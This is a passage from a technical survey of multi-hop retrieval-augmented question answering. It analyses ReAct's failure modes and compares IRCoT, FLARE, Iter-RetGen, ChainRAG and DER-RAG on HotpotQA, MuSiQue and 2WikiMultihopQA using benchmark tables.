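To see why ReAct and chain of thought failed, Yao and colleagues labeled 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect answers from each method. The percentages below are shares of the incorrect runs.

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Not applicable |
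| Made-up facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer that did not match the reference | 29% | 28% |

ReAct's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 50, so the number of runs was probably slightly different. With samples this small, each figure could be off by 10 points or more, but the difference in made-up facts is too large to be due to chance. In one example, a model using only chain-of-thought reasoning gave 1916 as the year a scientific journal from an organization in the Bronx first appeared, while the reference answer is 1909. A ReAct model can check such a date before using it.

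ReAct's most distinctive error was looping, where the model kept repeating its previous thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspect that *greedy decoding*, in which a model always writes the most likely next word, caused this. After a failed search, the most likely continuation can be the same thought again, and each repetition makes the next one more likely.

Some of the errors classed as reasoning errors were bad decompositions. One question lists nine cast members of *Hairspray* and asks for the middle name of the actress who appeared alongside them. The model planned to search for all nine and began with Harvey Fierstein, then Linda Hart. It could not have finished that plan in seven steps, and a search for the musical itself might have found the whole cast at once. Yao and colleagues count this run as a reasoning error because they have no separate category for bad decompositions.

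Even when the final answer was correct, the reasoning or facts were wrong in 14% of chain of thought's runs and 6% of ReAct's. One such ReAct run was on a question about which of two board games, *San Marco* and *About Time*, came out first. The search for San Marco returned a district of Venice. The model then identified *About Time* from memory as a 2013 film and concluded that San Marco was older, which was marked correct.

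These labels allow a rough correction of the main scores. Adding the right answers that exact match rejected and removing the lucky ones gives about 47% for ReAct and 45% for chain of thought. This reverses their order, but the samples are too small to show that ReAct was better. The two methods were about equally accurate on HotpotQA, and ReAct's correct answers were more often based on correct facts.

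### Why search did not beat memory

PaLM scored 28.7 on HotpotQA with neither reasoning nor search, so searching could help only on the questions it still got wrong. The search tool was also poor.

The tool required an article title, not a description. When the model searched for "goddess frigg", it got a list of similar titles and needed another step to search for "Frigg". A title shared by several things could return the wrong article, as with the board game. Questions that described something without naming it were harder still. To find the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra", the model had to guess a title or produce his name from its training. A BM25 or dense retriever could match the description directly.

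The five-sentence limit probably did less harm, because HotpotQA's questions are based on the first paragraphs of articles. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their search tool was much weaker than the best retrievers of the time. They chose it to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to make the model reason about what to look up. The experiment is therefore a fair test of alternating reasoning with search, though it is a poor measure of how much search can add.

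Yao and colleagues found that a useless search derailed the model's reasoning, and the model then struggled to come up with a better query. The fixed format also limited how the model could reason, which they give as one reason for its higher rate of reasoning errors.

The scoring could also penalize search. One question asked for the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was made. ReAct found the current figure on Wikipedia, but it didn't match the outdated reference answer.

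Even this tool helped on FEVER, where many false claims differ from the truth in one detail, as in "*Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010". Chain-of-thought reasoning treated the date as correct. The claim names the relevant article, so ReAct needed only one search to find that the film came out in 2007.

Later work shows that the same loop can find evidence well with a better tool. *FrugalRAG* (Java, Koundinyan and colleagues, 2025) let a model write up to ten free-text queries in a ReAct loop and sent each one to a retriever. On HotpotQA, the loop reached a recall of 63%, higher than that of Search-R1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to search. This suggests that the loop itself was not what held ReAct back in 2022, though higher recall does not show that the model answered more questions correctly.

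### Training smaller models on successful runs

On the smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, prompting with ReAct worked worse than the other three basic methods, which were plain answers, chain of thought and acting only. Models of that size had trouble learning from six examples both how to reason and how to use the commands.

Yao and colleagues then ran the large model with ReAct on training questions, kept 3,000 runs that ended in the correct answer, and trained the smaller models to reproduce the thoughts, actions and observations in those runs. They did the same for the other three methods. After this training, ReAct became the best of the four at both sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with ReAct outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the 62-billion model trained with ReAct outperformed every prompting method on the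 540-billion model.

They attribute the reversal to what each kind of example teaches. A plain answer or a chain of thought teaches the model particular facts, some of them made up, and those facts seldom help with a new question. A run that includes searches teaches it how to look facts up, which works for any question. The training curves fit this explanation, since models trained on plain answers and chains of thought soon got worse with further training, while those trained on searches generally kept improving.

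If the labeled sample is representative, about 6% of the 3,000 runs kept for their correct answers still contained faulty reasoning or facts. Even so, the result is the paper's strongest evidence for ReAct as a way to answer questions. Reinforcement learning later extended this use of correct answers by rewarding models for searches that lead to them.

### Do the examples do the work?

ReAct's most impressive results came outside question answering, in AlfWorld, a text-based game in which an agent must carry out household tasks such as finding a knife, washing it and putting it on a countertop. ReAct completed 71% of the games with its best prompt and 57% on average across six prompts, against 45% for the best acting-only prompt. Each prompt contained two worked examples of the type of task being tested, such as cleaning an object.

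In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argue that this resemblance explains ReAct's success and that the thoughts contribute little. They changed one part of the examples at a time and measured how often newer models completed the games. An expanded version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an acting-only prompt, more models and an online shopping task. The table shows some of its AlfWorld results as percentages of games completed.

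| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did slightly better when the thoughts were replaced with placebo thoughts, which gave generic advice such as to take a deep breath and work step by step. Performance should have collapsed if it depended on the content of the thoughts. It did collapse when both examples showed a different type of task from the one being tested, even though the tasks share most of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct also fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the test asked for two.

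The evidence that examples matter is strong, but the evidence that thoughts don't matter is mixed. Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30% with placebo thoughts, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance even with only 60 games per prompt. The dependence on similar examples looks like a weakness of few-shot prompting with these models, whether or not the thoughts alternate with actions. When Bhambri and colleagues put all the thoughts at the start for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took both examples from another task, success fell from 46.6% to 10.4%.

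Some of the low scores are also due to strict formatting. GPT-4o completed no AlfWorld games under any prompt because it kept adding explanations that the game could not read as commands. In the shopping task, every model scored below 9% with every prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether thoughts helped.

### How far the criticism reaches

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only household planning, not HotpotQA or FEVER. Their criticism could still apply to question answering, but the two settings differ in how closely the examples match the test.

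ReAct always used examples that matched the type of task in AlfWorld, but it used the same six examples for every HotpotQA question. Four of them are comparisons, such as which of two magazines started first. A fifth mentions a singer's song about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, but needs only the article on Milhouse. Only the Colorado question is a chain that needs several articles. Chains are more common than comparisons in HotpotQA, so most of ReAct's correct answers can't have depended on a close match. However, the six examples come from the same dataset as the test questions, and they show its style and the expected length of an answer. A direct test would be to give a model only comparison examples and then ask it chain questions.

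The finding about moving the thoughts to the start applies only partly to multi-hop questions. A household agent can plan to find an object, take it and put it somewhere before it has seen the room. Bhambri and colleagues note that they could move the thoughts only because the AlfWorld environment does not change on its own. For the Lost Gravity question, a model can also plan to find the manufacturer and then its country, but it must read the first result before it can write the second query. It may not need to write a thought in between, because an acting-only model can copy "Mack Rides" from the observation into its next command.

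Yao and colleagues' results support this reading, since removing the thoughts from ReAct lowered its HotpotQA score by only 1.7 points. ReAct outperformed acting alone mostly in the household game.

Newer evidence suggests that how much thoughts help depends on training. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) compares models with and without *thinking mode*, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it responds. Thinking generally helped systems that rely on prompting, including IRCoT, which uses each sentence of reasoning as the next query, and the gains were often largest on multi-hop questions. It helped Search-R1 little. Training with thinking led that model to search less and write more, which hurts most when a question needs several searches.

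In *AdaptR1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide at each step whether to think. A model could write either its reasoning or a short marker meaning "no thinking", and it earned a bonus for skipping thoughts if its answer was correct. One test started from Graph-R1, a system that searches a graph of facts. On HotpotQA, its average thinking text fell from 104 tokens (word pieces) to 10, which is probably little more than the marker itself, and F1 rose from 63.6 to 64.4. With Search-R1, which searches ordinary passages, thinking text on HotpotQA fell by only 36%, and F1 again rose slightly.

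The model kept more of its thoughts on MuSiQue, where chains are longer, but it still skipped about half of them, and the thinking text shrank by 42%. Each test used only 128 questions, so the small gains in F1 mean little, but large cuts in reasoning clearly did not ruin the answers. Most of the waste was in the early planning steps, not in the final step that puts the evidence together. Wang and colleagues also found cases where skipping a thought led to a worse answer. The model also had to learn when to skip. Before training, with the same prompt, it skipped 13% of its thoughts on MuSiQue and scored an F1 of only 8.4.

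The criticism is therefore right that a thought before every action is not essential, at least for question answering by models that have learned to search. It does not show that multi-hop systems can work without feedback from earlier searches, and written reasoning still helps models that rely on prompting alone.

### The loop in current tool calling

*Tool calling* makes ReAct's loop a standard feature of language models. A developer describes the available tools. The model writes a call that names a tool and its input, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then reasons again, makes another call, or answers.

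A prompt in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) closely follows ReAct. It tells the model to think about what information it needs, write a search query between two tags, read the results between another pair, repeat as often as necessary, and then write the final answer between a third pair. The tags replace ReAct's search and finish commands, there is no lookup command, and one worked example replaces ReAct's six. The search tool is a dense retriever, so the model can describe the information it needs instead of guessing an article's title. For Lost Gravity, the first query could be "Who manufactured the Lost Gravity roller coaster?"

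Java and colleagues describe the same loop in symbols. At hop *h*, the model writes a thought *T<sub>h</sub>*, an action *A<sub>h</sub>* and a search query *S<sub>h</sub>*, and the retriever *R* returns a set of documents:

$$D_h = R(S_h)$$

The model receives the question and everything from the earlier hops before it writes the next three items. It stops when it outputs the action "finish" or reaches a fixed limit on hops. Unlike in the original ReAct, a separate model then reads the collected documents and writes the answer.

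Wang and colleagues' models also alternate between thinking and searching until they answer, but they can leave a thought blank. When they do, the search queries are the only written record of how they split the question.

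## Using each reasoning sentence as the next search query

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, introduced IRCoT (interleaved retrieval guided by chain of thought). A ReAct model writes a thought and then a separate search command, whereas IRCoT sends the reasoning itself to the retriever. IRCoT's model needs no extra training, writes no sub-questions and has no list of actions to choose from.

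### The algorithm

IRCoT needs a retriever, a language model and a few worked examples, each with a question, a chain of thought and the paragraphs that support it. Its main setting is *K*, the number of paragraphs each search returns.

1. The system searches with the question and collects the top *K* paragraphs.
2. The model receives the question, the paragraphs collected so far and the sentences it has already written, and continues the chain of thought. The system keeps the first new sentence and discards the rest.
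3. The system searches with that sentence and adds up to *K* more paragraphs to the collection, which can hold 15 at most.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a sentence contains "answer is:" or eight steps have passed.
5. A separate reader, which can be the same model with a new prompt, receives the paragraphs and answers the question from scratch.

Discarding the extra sentences matters because a model often continues straight to an answer, and anything after the first new sentence may rely on facts that no search has retrieved yet.

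The table shows a reasoning chain for the Lost Gravity question. Trivedi and colleagues wrote it by hand as one of their worked examples, so it illustrates the method and is not a recorded run.

| Query | What the search adds | Next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | The article on the ride | The Lost Gravity (roller coaster) was manufactured by Mack Rides. |
| The sentence about the manufacturer | The article on Mack Rides | Mack Rides is a German company. |
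| The sentence about the company | Little that is new | So the answer is: Germany. |

The run takes three searches and four model calls, one for each of the three sentences and one for the reader. The third search is unnecessary because IRCoT searches after every sentence that lacks the answer phrase, even when it already has all the evidence.

### Why a statement can serve as a query

BM25 only matches words, so a query does not have to be a question. The sentence about the manufacturer contains "Mack" and "Rides", which the original question lacked. It also repeats "Lost" and "Gravity", which favor the article on the ride, so *K* has to be large enough to retrieve both that article and the one on Mack Rides.

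A sub-question describes the information still missing, whereas an IRCoT query states what the model has just inferred. That is enough when the sentence names the bridge entity, as it does here, but it is less helpful when the next step concerns something else. For example, to answer whether *La La Land* or *Tenet* has the older director, a chain might first name Damien Chazelle as the director of *La La Land* and then turn to *Tenet*. Searching with the sentence about Chazelle does not help to find the director of *Tenet*. It can still find Chazelle's date of birth, which the model can use later because IRCoT keeps the paragraphs it retrieves.

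When the retrieved paragraphs do not contain the next fact, the model may guess, and the guess becomes the query. How much a wrong guess hurts the search depends on which part of the sentence is wrong. In an example from *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2023), a model was asked how many people the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs can seat. It correctly named the Androscoggin Bank Colisée but gave it 5,948 seats, the capacity of another arena in the search results. The error did no harm because the name was enough to find the right article, which gives 3,677 seats.

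A wrong name in a reasoning sentence can mislead the next search. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* that searching with the false sentence "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" may return misleading pages, since he attended the University of Delaware. Such an error can spread through a chain of reasoning. If a model guessed that the Dutch firm Vekoma had built Lost Gravity, the next search would find good evidence that Vekoma is Dutch, and the model would wrongly answer "the Netherlands". IRCoT has no step for revising an earlier sentence. Its reader can still ignore the faulty chain, but only if the right paragraphs are in the collection.

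### The original experiment

Trivedi and colleagues tested IRCoT on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and IIRC. Each IIRC question is about a passage that leaves out some of the information needed to answer it. The retriever was BM25, and the models were GPT-3 and several sizes of Flan-T5. The comparison system searched once, using the question as the query. Both systems could return up to 15 paragraphs, so IRCoT's advantage did not come from being allowed to retrieve more text.

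With GPT-3, recall rose by 11.3 points on HotpotQA, 22.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 12.5 on MuSiQue and 21.2 on IIRC. The table gives F1 scores for the final answers.

| Model and method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no search | 47.5 | 41.2 | 25.2 | 52.1 |
| GPT-3, one search | 53.6 | 54.8 | 29.4 | 49.8 |
| GPT-3, IRCoT | 60.7 | 68.0 | 36.5 | 49.9 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, one search | 49.7 | 51.2 | 25.8 | 40.0 |
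| Flan-T5-XXL, IRCoT | 59.1 | 66.5 | 30.8 | 42.5 |

GPT-3 gained 7.1 to 13.2 points of F1 on the first three datasets but nothing on IIRC, despite the large rise in recall there. It did best on IIRC with no search, which suggests that it could already answer many of the questions from its training.

With IRCoT, even a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model beat GPT-3 with a single search on all three of the other datasets. Decomposed Prompting needed a GPT-3-sized model to write its decompositions, but IRCoT only requires the model to write the next sentence, which a small model can do. When both methods used the same GPT-3 model and BM25, IRCoT scored about 7 points higher than Decomposed Prompting on HotpotQA and 6 higher on MuSiQue, but 3 lower on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose template-based questions are easy to split. The tests used different samples of questions, so only the larger gaps are meaningful.

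Trivedi and colleagues also checked GPT-3's chains of thought by hand for 40 questions from each dataset, counting a chain as faulty if it contained at least one false fact. Answering from memory produced the most faulty chains and IRCoT the fewest. IRCoT produced 50% fewer faulty chains than a single search on HotpotQA and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA. One MuSiQue question asks when the governorship ended in the city where the author of *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died. After a single search, GPT-3 correctly named Pope John XXIII but placed his death in Rome and answered 1870. With IRCoT, it placed his death in Vatican City and correctly answered 1952. The samples are small, and a chain with a false fact can still end in the right answer.

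### Why IRCoT has a separate reader

The model has usually written an answer by the time retrieval ends, but Trivedi and colleagues added a reader because taking the answer from the model's chain of reasoning usually gave worse results. Without the reader, F1 on MuSiQue fell from 36.5 to 31.5 with GPT-3 and from 30.8 to 24.9 with Flan-T5-XXL.

One likely reason is that the model writes each sentence before the later searches have run, while the reader has all the evidence at once. Shao and colleagues make this objection to interleaved methods in general.

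That explanation fits GPT-3 better than Flan-T5. The Flan-T5 reader answered directly, without a chain of thought, and scored 66.5 F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA. When it had to write a chain, its F1 was only 55.1, lower than the 60.9 from the chain written during retrieval. Flan-T5's gain therefore seems to have come from dropping the written reasoning, not from reading the evidence again.

### FLARE: searching when the next sentence is doubtful

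IRCoT searches after every sentence and looks backward for its query. FLARE, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, uses the *next* sentence instead, and searches only when the model is unsure of it. After a first search with the question, it works as follows:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved passages in its input.
2. The system checks the probability that the model gave to each token. If none falls below a threshold, it keeps the sentence and moves on.
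3. Otherwise, it turns the draft into a query. It can delete the least likely words, or have a model write a question whose answer would be the doubtful phrase.
4. It searches, and the model rewrites the sentence with the new passages in its input. The passages from earlier searches are gone by then, which saves space.

Suppose the model has identified Mack Rides and drafts "Mack Rides is a Dutch company", with a low probability for "Dutch". The system deletes that word and searches with the rest, which keeps the company's name and removes the error. In the Biden example, the question would be "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

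Jiang and colleagues compared several kinds of query on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, using the same GPT-3.5 model and BM25 for all of them.

| What the system searches with | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The question, once | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| The previous sentence | 39.0 | 49.2 |
| The previous 16 tokens | 43.2 | 52.3 |
| A search command that the model writes into its answer | 42.4 | 49.8 |
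| A sub-question, as in Self-Ask | 47.8 | 56.4 |
| The whole next sentence | 48.8 | 57.6 |
| The next sentence without its doubtful words (FLARE) | 51.0 | 59.7 |

Searching with a sub-question worked about as well as searching with the whole next sentence, probably because both describe what the model needs next. Searching with the previous sentence worked no better than searching once. Jiang and colleagues suspect that consecutive sentences in this dataset often concern different people or relations.

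The weak result from using the previous sentence as the query is compatible with IRCoT's 13-point gain on the same dataset. Jiang and colleagues' version discarded old passages, supplied only two documents at a time and had no separate reader. IRCoT can use a passage several sentences after finding it, so a badly timed query does less harm.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, FLARE's results stopped improving once it searched for about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, accuracy fell when it searched for more than half, because unnecessary passages interfered with its answers. FLARE also relies on low token probabilities to detect mistakes, so if the model gives "Dutch" a high probability, FLARE keeps the false sentence without searching. The method needs software that reports these probabilities.

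### Iter-RetGen: searching with a whole draft

Shao and colleagues' method, Iter-RetGen, does not interrupt the model at all. The model searches with the question and writes a complete chain of thought and answer. The system then searches with the question and that draft together, and the model writes a new answer. In symbols, round *t* is:

$$y_t = M(D_{y_{t-1} \Vert q},\, q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *y<sub>t−1</sub>* is the previous draft, *D* is the set of passages found by searching with *q* and *y<sub>t−1</sub>* joined together, and *M* is the model. The first round has no draft, so it is ordinary RAG with a chain of thought. In later rounds the model receives the new passages but not its old draft, so the draft affects the answer only through the search.

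With a GPT-3.5 model and a dense retriever returning five paragraphs per search, most of the improvement in retrieval came from the second round. The share of questions whose retrieved paragraphs mentioned the answer rose from 49.5% to 66.1% on HotpotQA and from 29.0% to 45.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Five more rounds added only about one point on each. On MuSiQue, the share rose from 18.6% to 32.3%, but Shao and colleagues used only its two-hop questions. The early plateau is therefore weak evidence about questions that need more hops, where the second draft may still lack a bridge entity.

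When a language model graded the answers, two rounds of Iter-RetGen got 71.2% of HotpotQA questions right, compared with 64.8% for Self-Ask and 61.1% for ReAct. On MuSiQue, Self-Ask was slightly ahead, at 42.9% to 41.0%. Much of Iter-RetGen's advantage on HotpotQA came from questions the model could already answer without searching, apparently because letting it write freely preserved its existing knowledge. Iter-RetGen got 88.0% of those questions right and Self-Ask 77.5%, while on the remaining questions they scored 54.4% and 52.0%.

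Searching with a whole draft gives the retriever more to match, but it also gives one early mistake more influence. Shao and colleagues examined 20 HotpotQA questions on which the system's answer was marked wrong after two rounds. In 10 of them, completely wrong reasoning in the first draft had misled the second search. In two, the system had all the evidence and still reasoned badly, and in five, the answer was correct but the scoring rejected it.

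### Queries and model calls compared

The last two columns below count the searches and model calls for the Lost Gravity question, assuming every step succeeds. FLARE's count also assumes that the model has low confidence only in the sentence about the company's country.

| Method | What goes to the retriever | When the model runs | Searches | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Ask | A sub-question | Once per sub-question, then once to finish | 2 | 3 |
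| Decomposed Prompting | A sub-question | Separately to write and to answer each step | 2 | 7 |
| ReAct | The text of a chosen search action | Once per action | 2 | 3 |
| IRCoT | The sentence just written | Once per sentence, then once to read | 3 | 4 |
| FLARE | The next sentence, if doubtful | Once per sentence, plus once per rewrite | 2 | 4 |
| Iter-RetGen | The question and a whole draft | Once per round | 2 | 2 |

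In Shao and colleagues' tests on multi-hop questions, ReAct and Self-Ask averaged about three calls, close to the counts here. But the calls differ in size. Iter-RetGen writes a full chain of thought each time, while IRCoT keeps one sentence per call but sends the model a growing set of paragraphs. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) identifies delay as the main drawback of all such methods, since each round has to search and generate before the next can start.

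In *From RAG to RICHES*, Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024) have a model retrieve evidence without calling a separate retriever. The model alternates between free text and quotations in one continuous output. When it writes a quotation, the software blocks every word that would depart from the text of the collection, so the quotation is itself the retrieved evidence. The software has to keep several candidate quotations open at once in case one proves unusable, so a single pass takes more computation than ordinary writing.

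### IRCoT as a baseline

IRCoT remains a common baseline and performs well against other methods under equal conditions. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared four search methods using BM25, the same limit of six searches and the same 7-billion-parameter reader, on 1,500 questions from each of two datasets. On HotpotQA, exact match was 43.4 for IRCoT, 42.3 for ReAct, 41.9 for Search-R1 and 35.0 for a planner that wrote all its queries in advance. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Search-R1 led IRCoT by 34.1 to 33.5. But IRCoT always used all six searches, while Search-R1 averaged fewer than four and was trained with a different retriever.

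Across the four methods, about a quarter of follow-up queries nearly repeated an earlier one and found almost no new gold passages. These near-repeats can also do harm if the system favors passages that turn up in several searches. With that rule, the share of 2WikiMultihopQA questions for which IRCoT's reader had every gold passage peaked after two or three searches and then fell by 10.9 points. The drop was only 0.3 points when Chen and colleagues removed the results of the near-repeats. *Beyond Static Retrieval* (2025), which applied IRCoT to systems that search graphs of facts, also found a large gain from the second round and little from later ones.

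How much IRCoT helps also depends on the model. In *RASER*, Li, Yan and Käfer (2026) tested a simplified version that adds a fact of at most five words to the query instead of searching with a sentence. On MuSiQue, compared with a single search, F1 rose from 23.6 to 37.6 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.3 to 57.7 with Gemma-3-31B, but fell from 48.8 to 45.5 with GPT-OSS-120B. They attribute this to larger models answering more from memory. When they replaced the correct answer in the retrieved passages with a false one, GPT-OSS-120B still gave the correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 9% for Llama-3-8B. But size alone can't explain the difference, because Mistral's 119-billion-parameter model gained more than either of the smaller ones, from 28.3 to 49.9.

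Estimates of IRCoT's token use vary even more. *A2RAG* (2026) measured 3.5 model calls and 30,000 tokens per question on HotpotQA, while Li and colleagues' version used 3,000 to 4,800 tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Trivedi and colleagues filled GPT-3's 8,000-token input with worked examples, so four calls could use about 32,000 tokens. Li and colleagues asked the model for a short fact and gave it only a few sample replies. Even the full method is fairly fast by current standards. *Finding What Matters* (2026) found that IRCoT and Iter-RetGen ran faster than Search-R1 and other recent systems on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

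Scores labeled "IRCoT" can come from quite different systems. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) rebuilt IRCoT with a dense retriever, three new passages per search and at most six rounds. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) took most of its baseline scores from earlier papers. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), IRCoT runs on GPT-3 while every other system runs on GPT-4o, so its lower score could simply reflect the older model. *LMMR* (2026) also quotes the original scores, but lists the model, retrieval setting and number of questions beside them.

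## Carrying each answer into the next search

IRCoT's next query is the sentence in which the model has just named the bridge entity, so the name carries over automatically. A system that writes sub-questions has to insert the name itself, for example by replacing "this author" in "What was the home city of this author?" with the author's name before searching.

The name carried into the next query also has to be correct. A query about the wrong author can still be clear and return good evidence, and the system then answers a different question with no sign of an error.

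### Sub-questions that lose the name

The question about the author's home city comes from *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The search returned irrelevant text and the system missed the correct answer, Vienna. The researchers call this problem *lost-in-retrieval*. To measure it, they compared the searches for the first two sub-questions of 300 random questions from each of MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. Recall in the top two results was 18.29% lower on average for the second sub-question.

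That figure seems to be a relative drop, because the gaps in the paper's detailed results are smaller in percentage points. Recall fell from 55.5% to 40.9% on MuSiQue, from 57.5% to 49.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 54.7% to 49.2% on HotpotQA.

When Zhu and colleagues filled in the missing names, recall for the second sub-question rose to 58.8%, 54.3% and 61.8%. On MuSiQue and HotpotQA, that is higher than recall for the first sub-question, so missing names probably explain most of the gap, rather than other difficulties such as a more obscure subject. The gain was smallest on 2WikiMultihopQA, where many questions are comparisons whose sub-questions already contain the names they need.

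One MuSiQue question asks which region of the country where S-Fone, a Vietnamese mobile operator, is based contains John Phan's birthplace. A system that did not rewrite later queries to include earlier answers correctly found that Phan was born in Da Nang. It then searched with "In which region of S-Fone is this place located?" The only name in that query is S-Fone, so the search returned an article about the company, and the system answered "Ho Chi Minh City", where S-Fone was founded. With the birthplace filled in, the query became "In which region of S-Fone is Da Nang, Vietnam located?" This query still incorrectly uses S-Fone as the name of a country, but "Da Nang" was enough to find the right passage, which gives the region as the South Central Coast.

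### ChainRAG's rewriting step

ChainRAG, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, adds a rewriting step between one answer and the next search:

1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions.
2. The system searches for the first sub-question, and the model answers it from the results.
3. The system checks whether the next sub-question contains a word such as "this", "it" or "they".
4. If so, the model receives that sub-question along with the earlier sub-questions and their answers, and rewrites it with the missing name.
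5. The system searches with the new version, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until no sub-questions remain.

If an earlier sub-question has no adequate answer, ChainRAG has no name to insert into the next one. Instead, it summarizes the text it found for the earlier sub-question and adds the summary to the context for the next.

ChainRAG splits the texts into sentences and links any two that share an important name, have similar meanings or appear close together. Each search starts from the three best-matching sentences and follows the links until a model classifies the collected text as sufficient or it reaches 3,000 words.

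The table gives F1 on 200 MuSiQue questions for three language models. ChainRAG can form its final answer from the sub-answers or from the retrieved sentences, and these scores use the sub-answers.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | GLM-4-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the question | 29.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Plain decomposition, without rewriting | 37.5 | 33.9 | 30.3 |
| Iter-RetGen, three rounds | 38.4 | 40.2 | 52.6 |
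| ChainRAG | 50.5 | 47.8 | 51.7 |

Plain decomposition helped two of the models but lowered GLM-4-Plus's score by 7.5 points. Zhu and colleagues take this as another sign of lost-in-retrieval. They may be right, but they do not report whether GLM-4-Plus left out names more often than the other models. With 200 questions, some of the drop could also be due to chance. On the other two datasets, decomposition raised GLM-4-Plus's score slightly.

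The rewriting step accounts for most of ChainRAG's advantage over plain decomposition. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, F1 with GPT-4o-mini on MuSiQue fell from 50.5 to 38.2, about the same score as plain decomposition. Removing the links between sentences lowered F1 only to 48.0. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where fewer sub-questions depend on earlier answers, removing the rewriting step lowered F1 by less than 3 points.

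With GLM-4-Plus, Iter-RetGen did slightly better than ChainRAG. It doesn't need to rewrite queries, because each new query already includes any bridge entity the model named in its draft answer.

ChainRAG's check for pronouns can miss a sub-question such as "Which country is the manufacturer from?", which lacks a name but contains none of the listed words. Lee and Lim (2026), in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation*, cite an average success rate of 79.3% for ChainRAG at recovering missing entities, which would leave about one in five still missing.

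ChainRAG has a smaller lead in a newer comparison. Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperProve*, ran eleven systems with the same dense retriever and the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, and graded the answers with a language model. ChainRAG got 60.0% right on MuSiQue and IRCoT got 56.7%. On the other two datasets, they were within about a point of each other. Rewriting therefore helps most in systems that write their sub-questions in advance, and has much less advantage over a method whose queries already include the names.

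### Writing the name in from the start

A system can also avoid the problem by waiting for the first answer before writing the second sub-question. Self-Ask (2022) works this way. Lee and Lim's system, DER-RAG, does the same for chain questions, with an explicit instruction to use the name rather than a pronoun. For comparison questions, it writes all the sub-questions at once because the original question already contains the names.

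Lee and Lim tested three ways of handling the name in an otherwise identical system with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows F1 on 200 questions from each dataset.

| When the system adds the name | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 39.4 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| Afterward, by rewriting as in ChainRAG | 45.4 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| While writing the sub-question | 49.9 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

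Adding the name while writing the sub-question worked best on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. This may be because a model that already has the answer can change the whole sub-question to suit it, while a rewriting step starts from wording chosen before the answer was known. The differences on HotpotQA are too small to mean much. Replacing ChainRAG's rewriting step with DER-RAG's method also raised ChainRAG's F1 on MuSiQue from 50.5 to 54.0.

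Neither study provides much evidence about carrying names through long chains. ChainRAG's prompt tells the model to write usually no more than two sub-questions, and DER-RAG never planned more than two for any of its 600 questions. Lee and Lim conclude that these datasets require two steps. But almost half of MuSiQue's development questions have three or four hops, so unless the 200 questions they used have unusually few hops, some of the sub-questions must have covered more than one.

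### Sentences that lose their subject

A name can also be missing from the evidence. Many systems search individual sentences because these match a query more precisely than whole passages do. But a sentence that begins with "He" or "It" may make no sense without the one before it. Lee and Lim call the resulting errors *lost-in-generation* because they occur after the search has succeeded.

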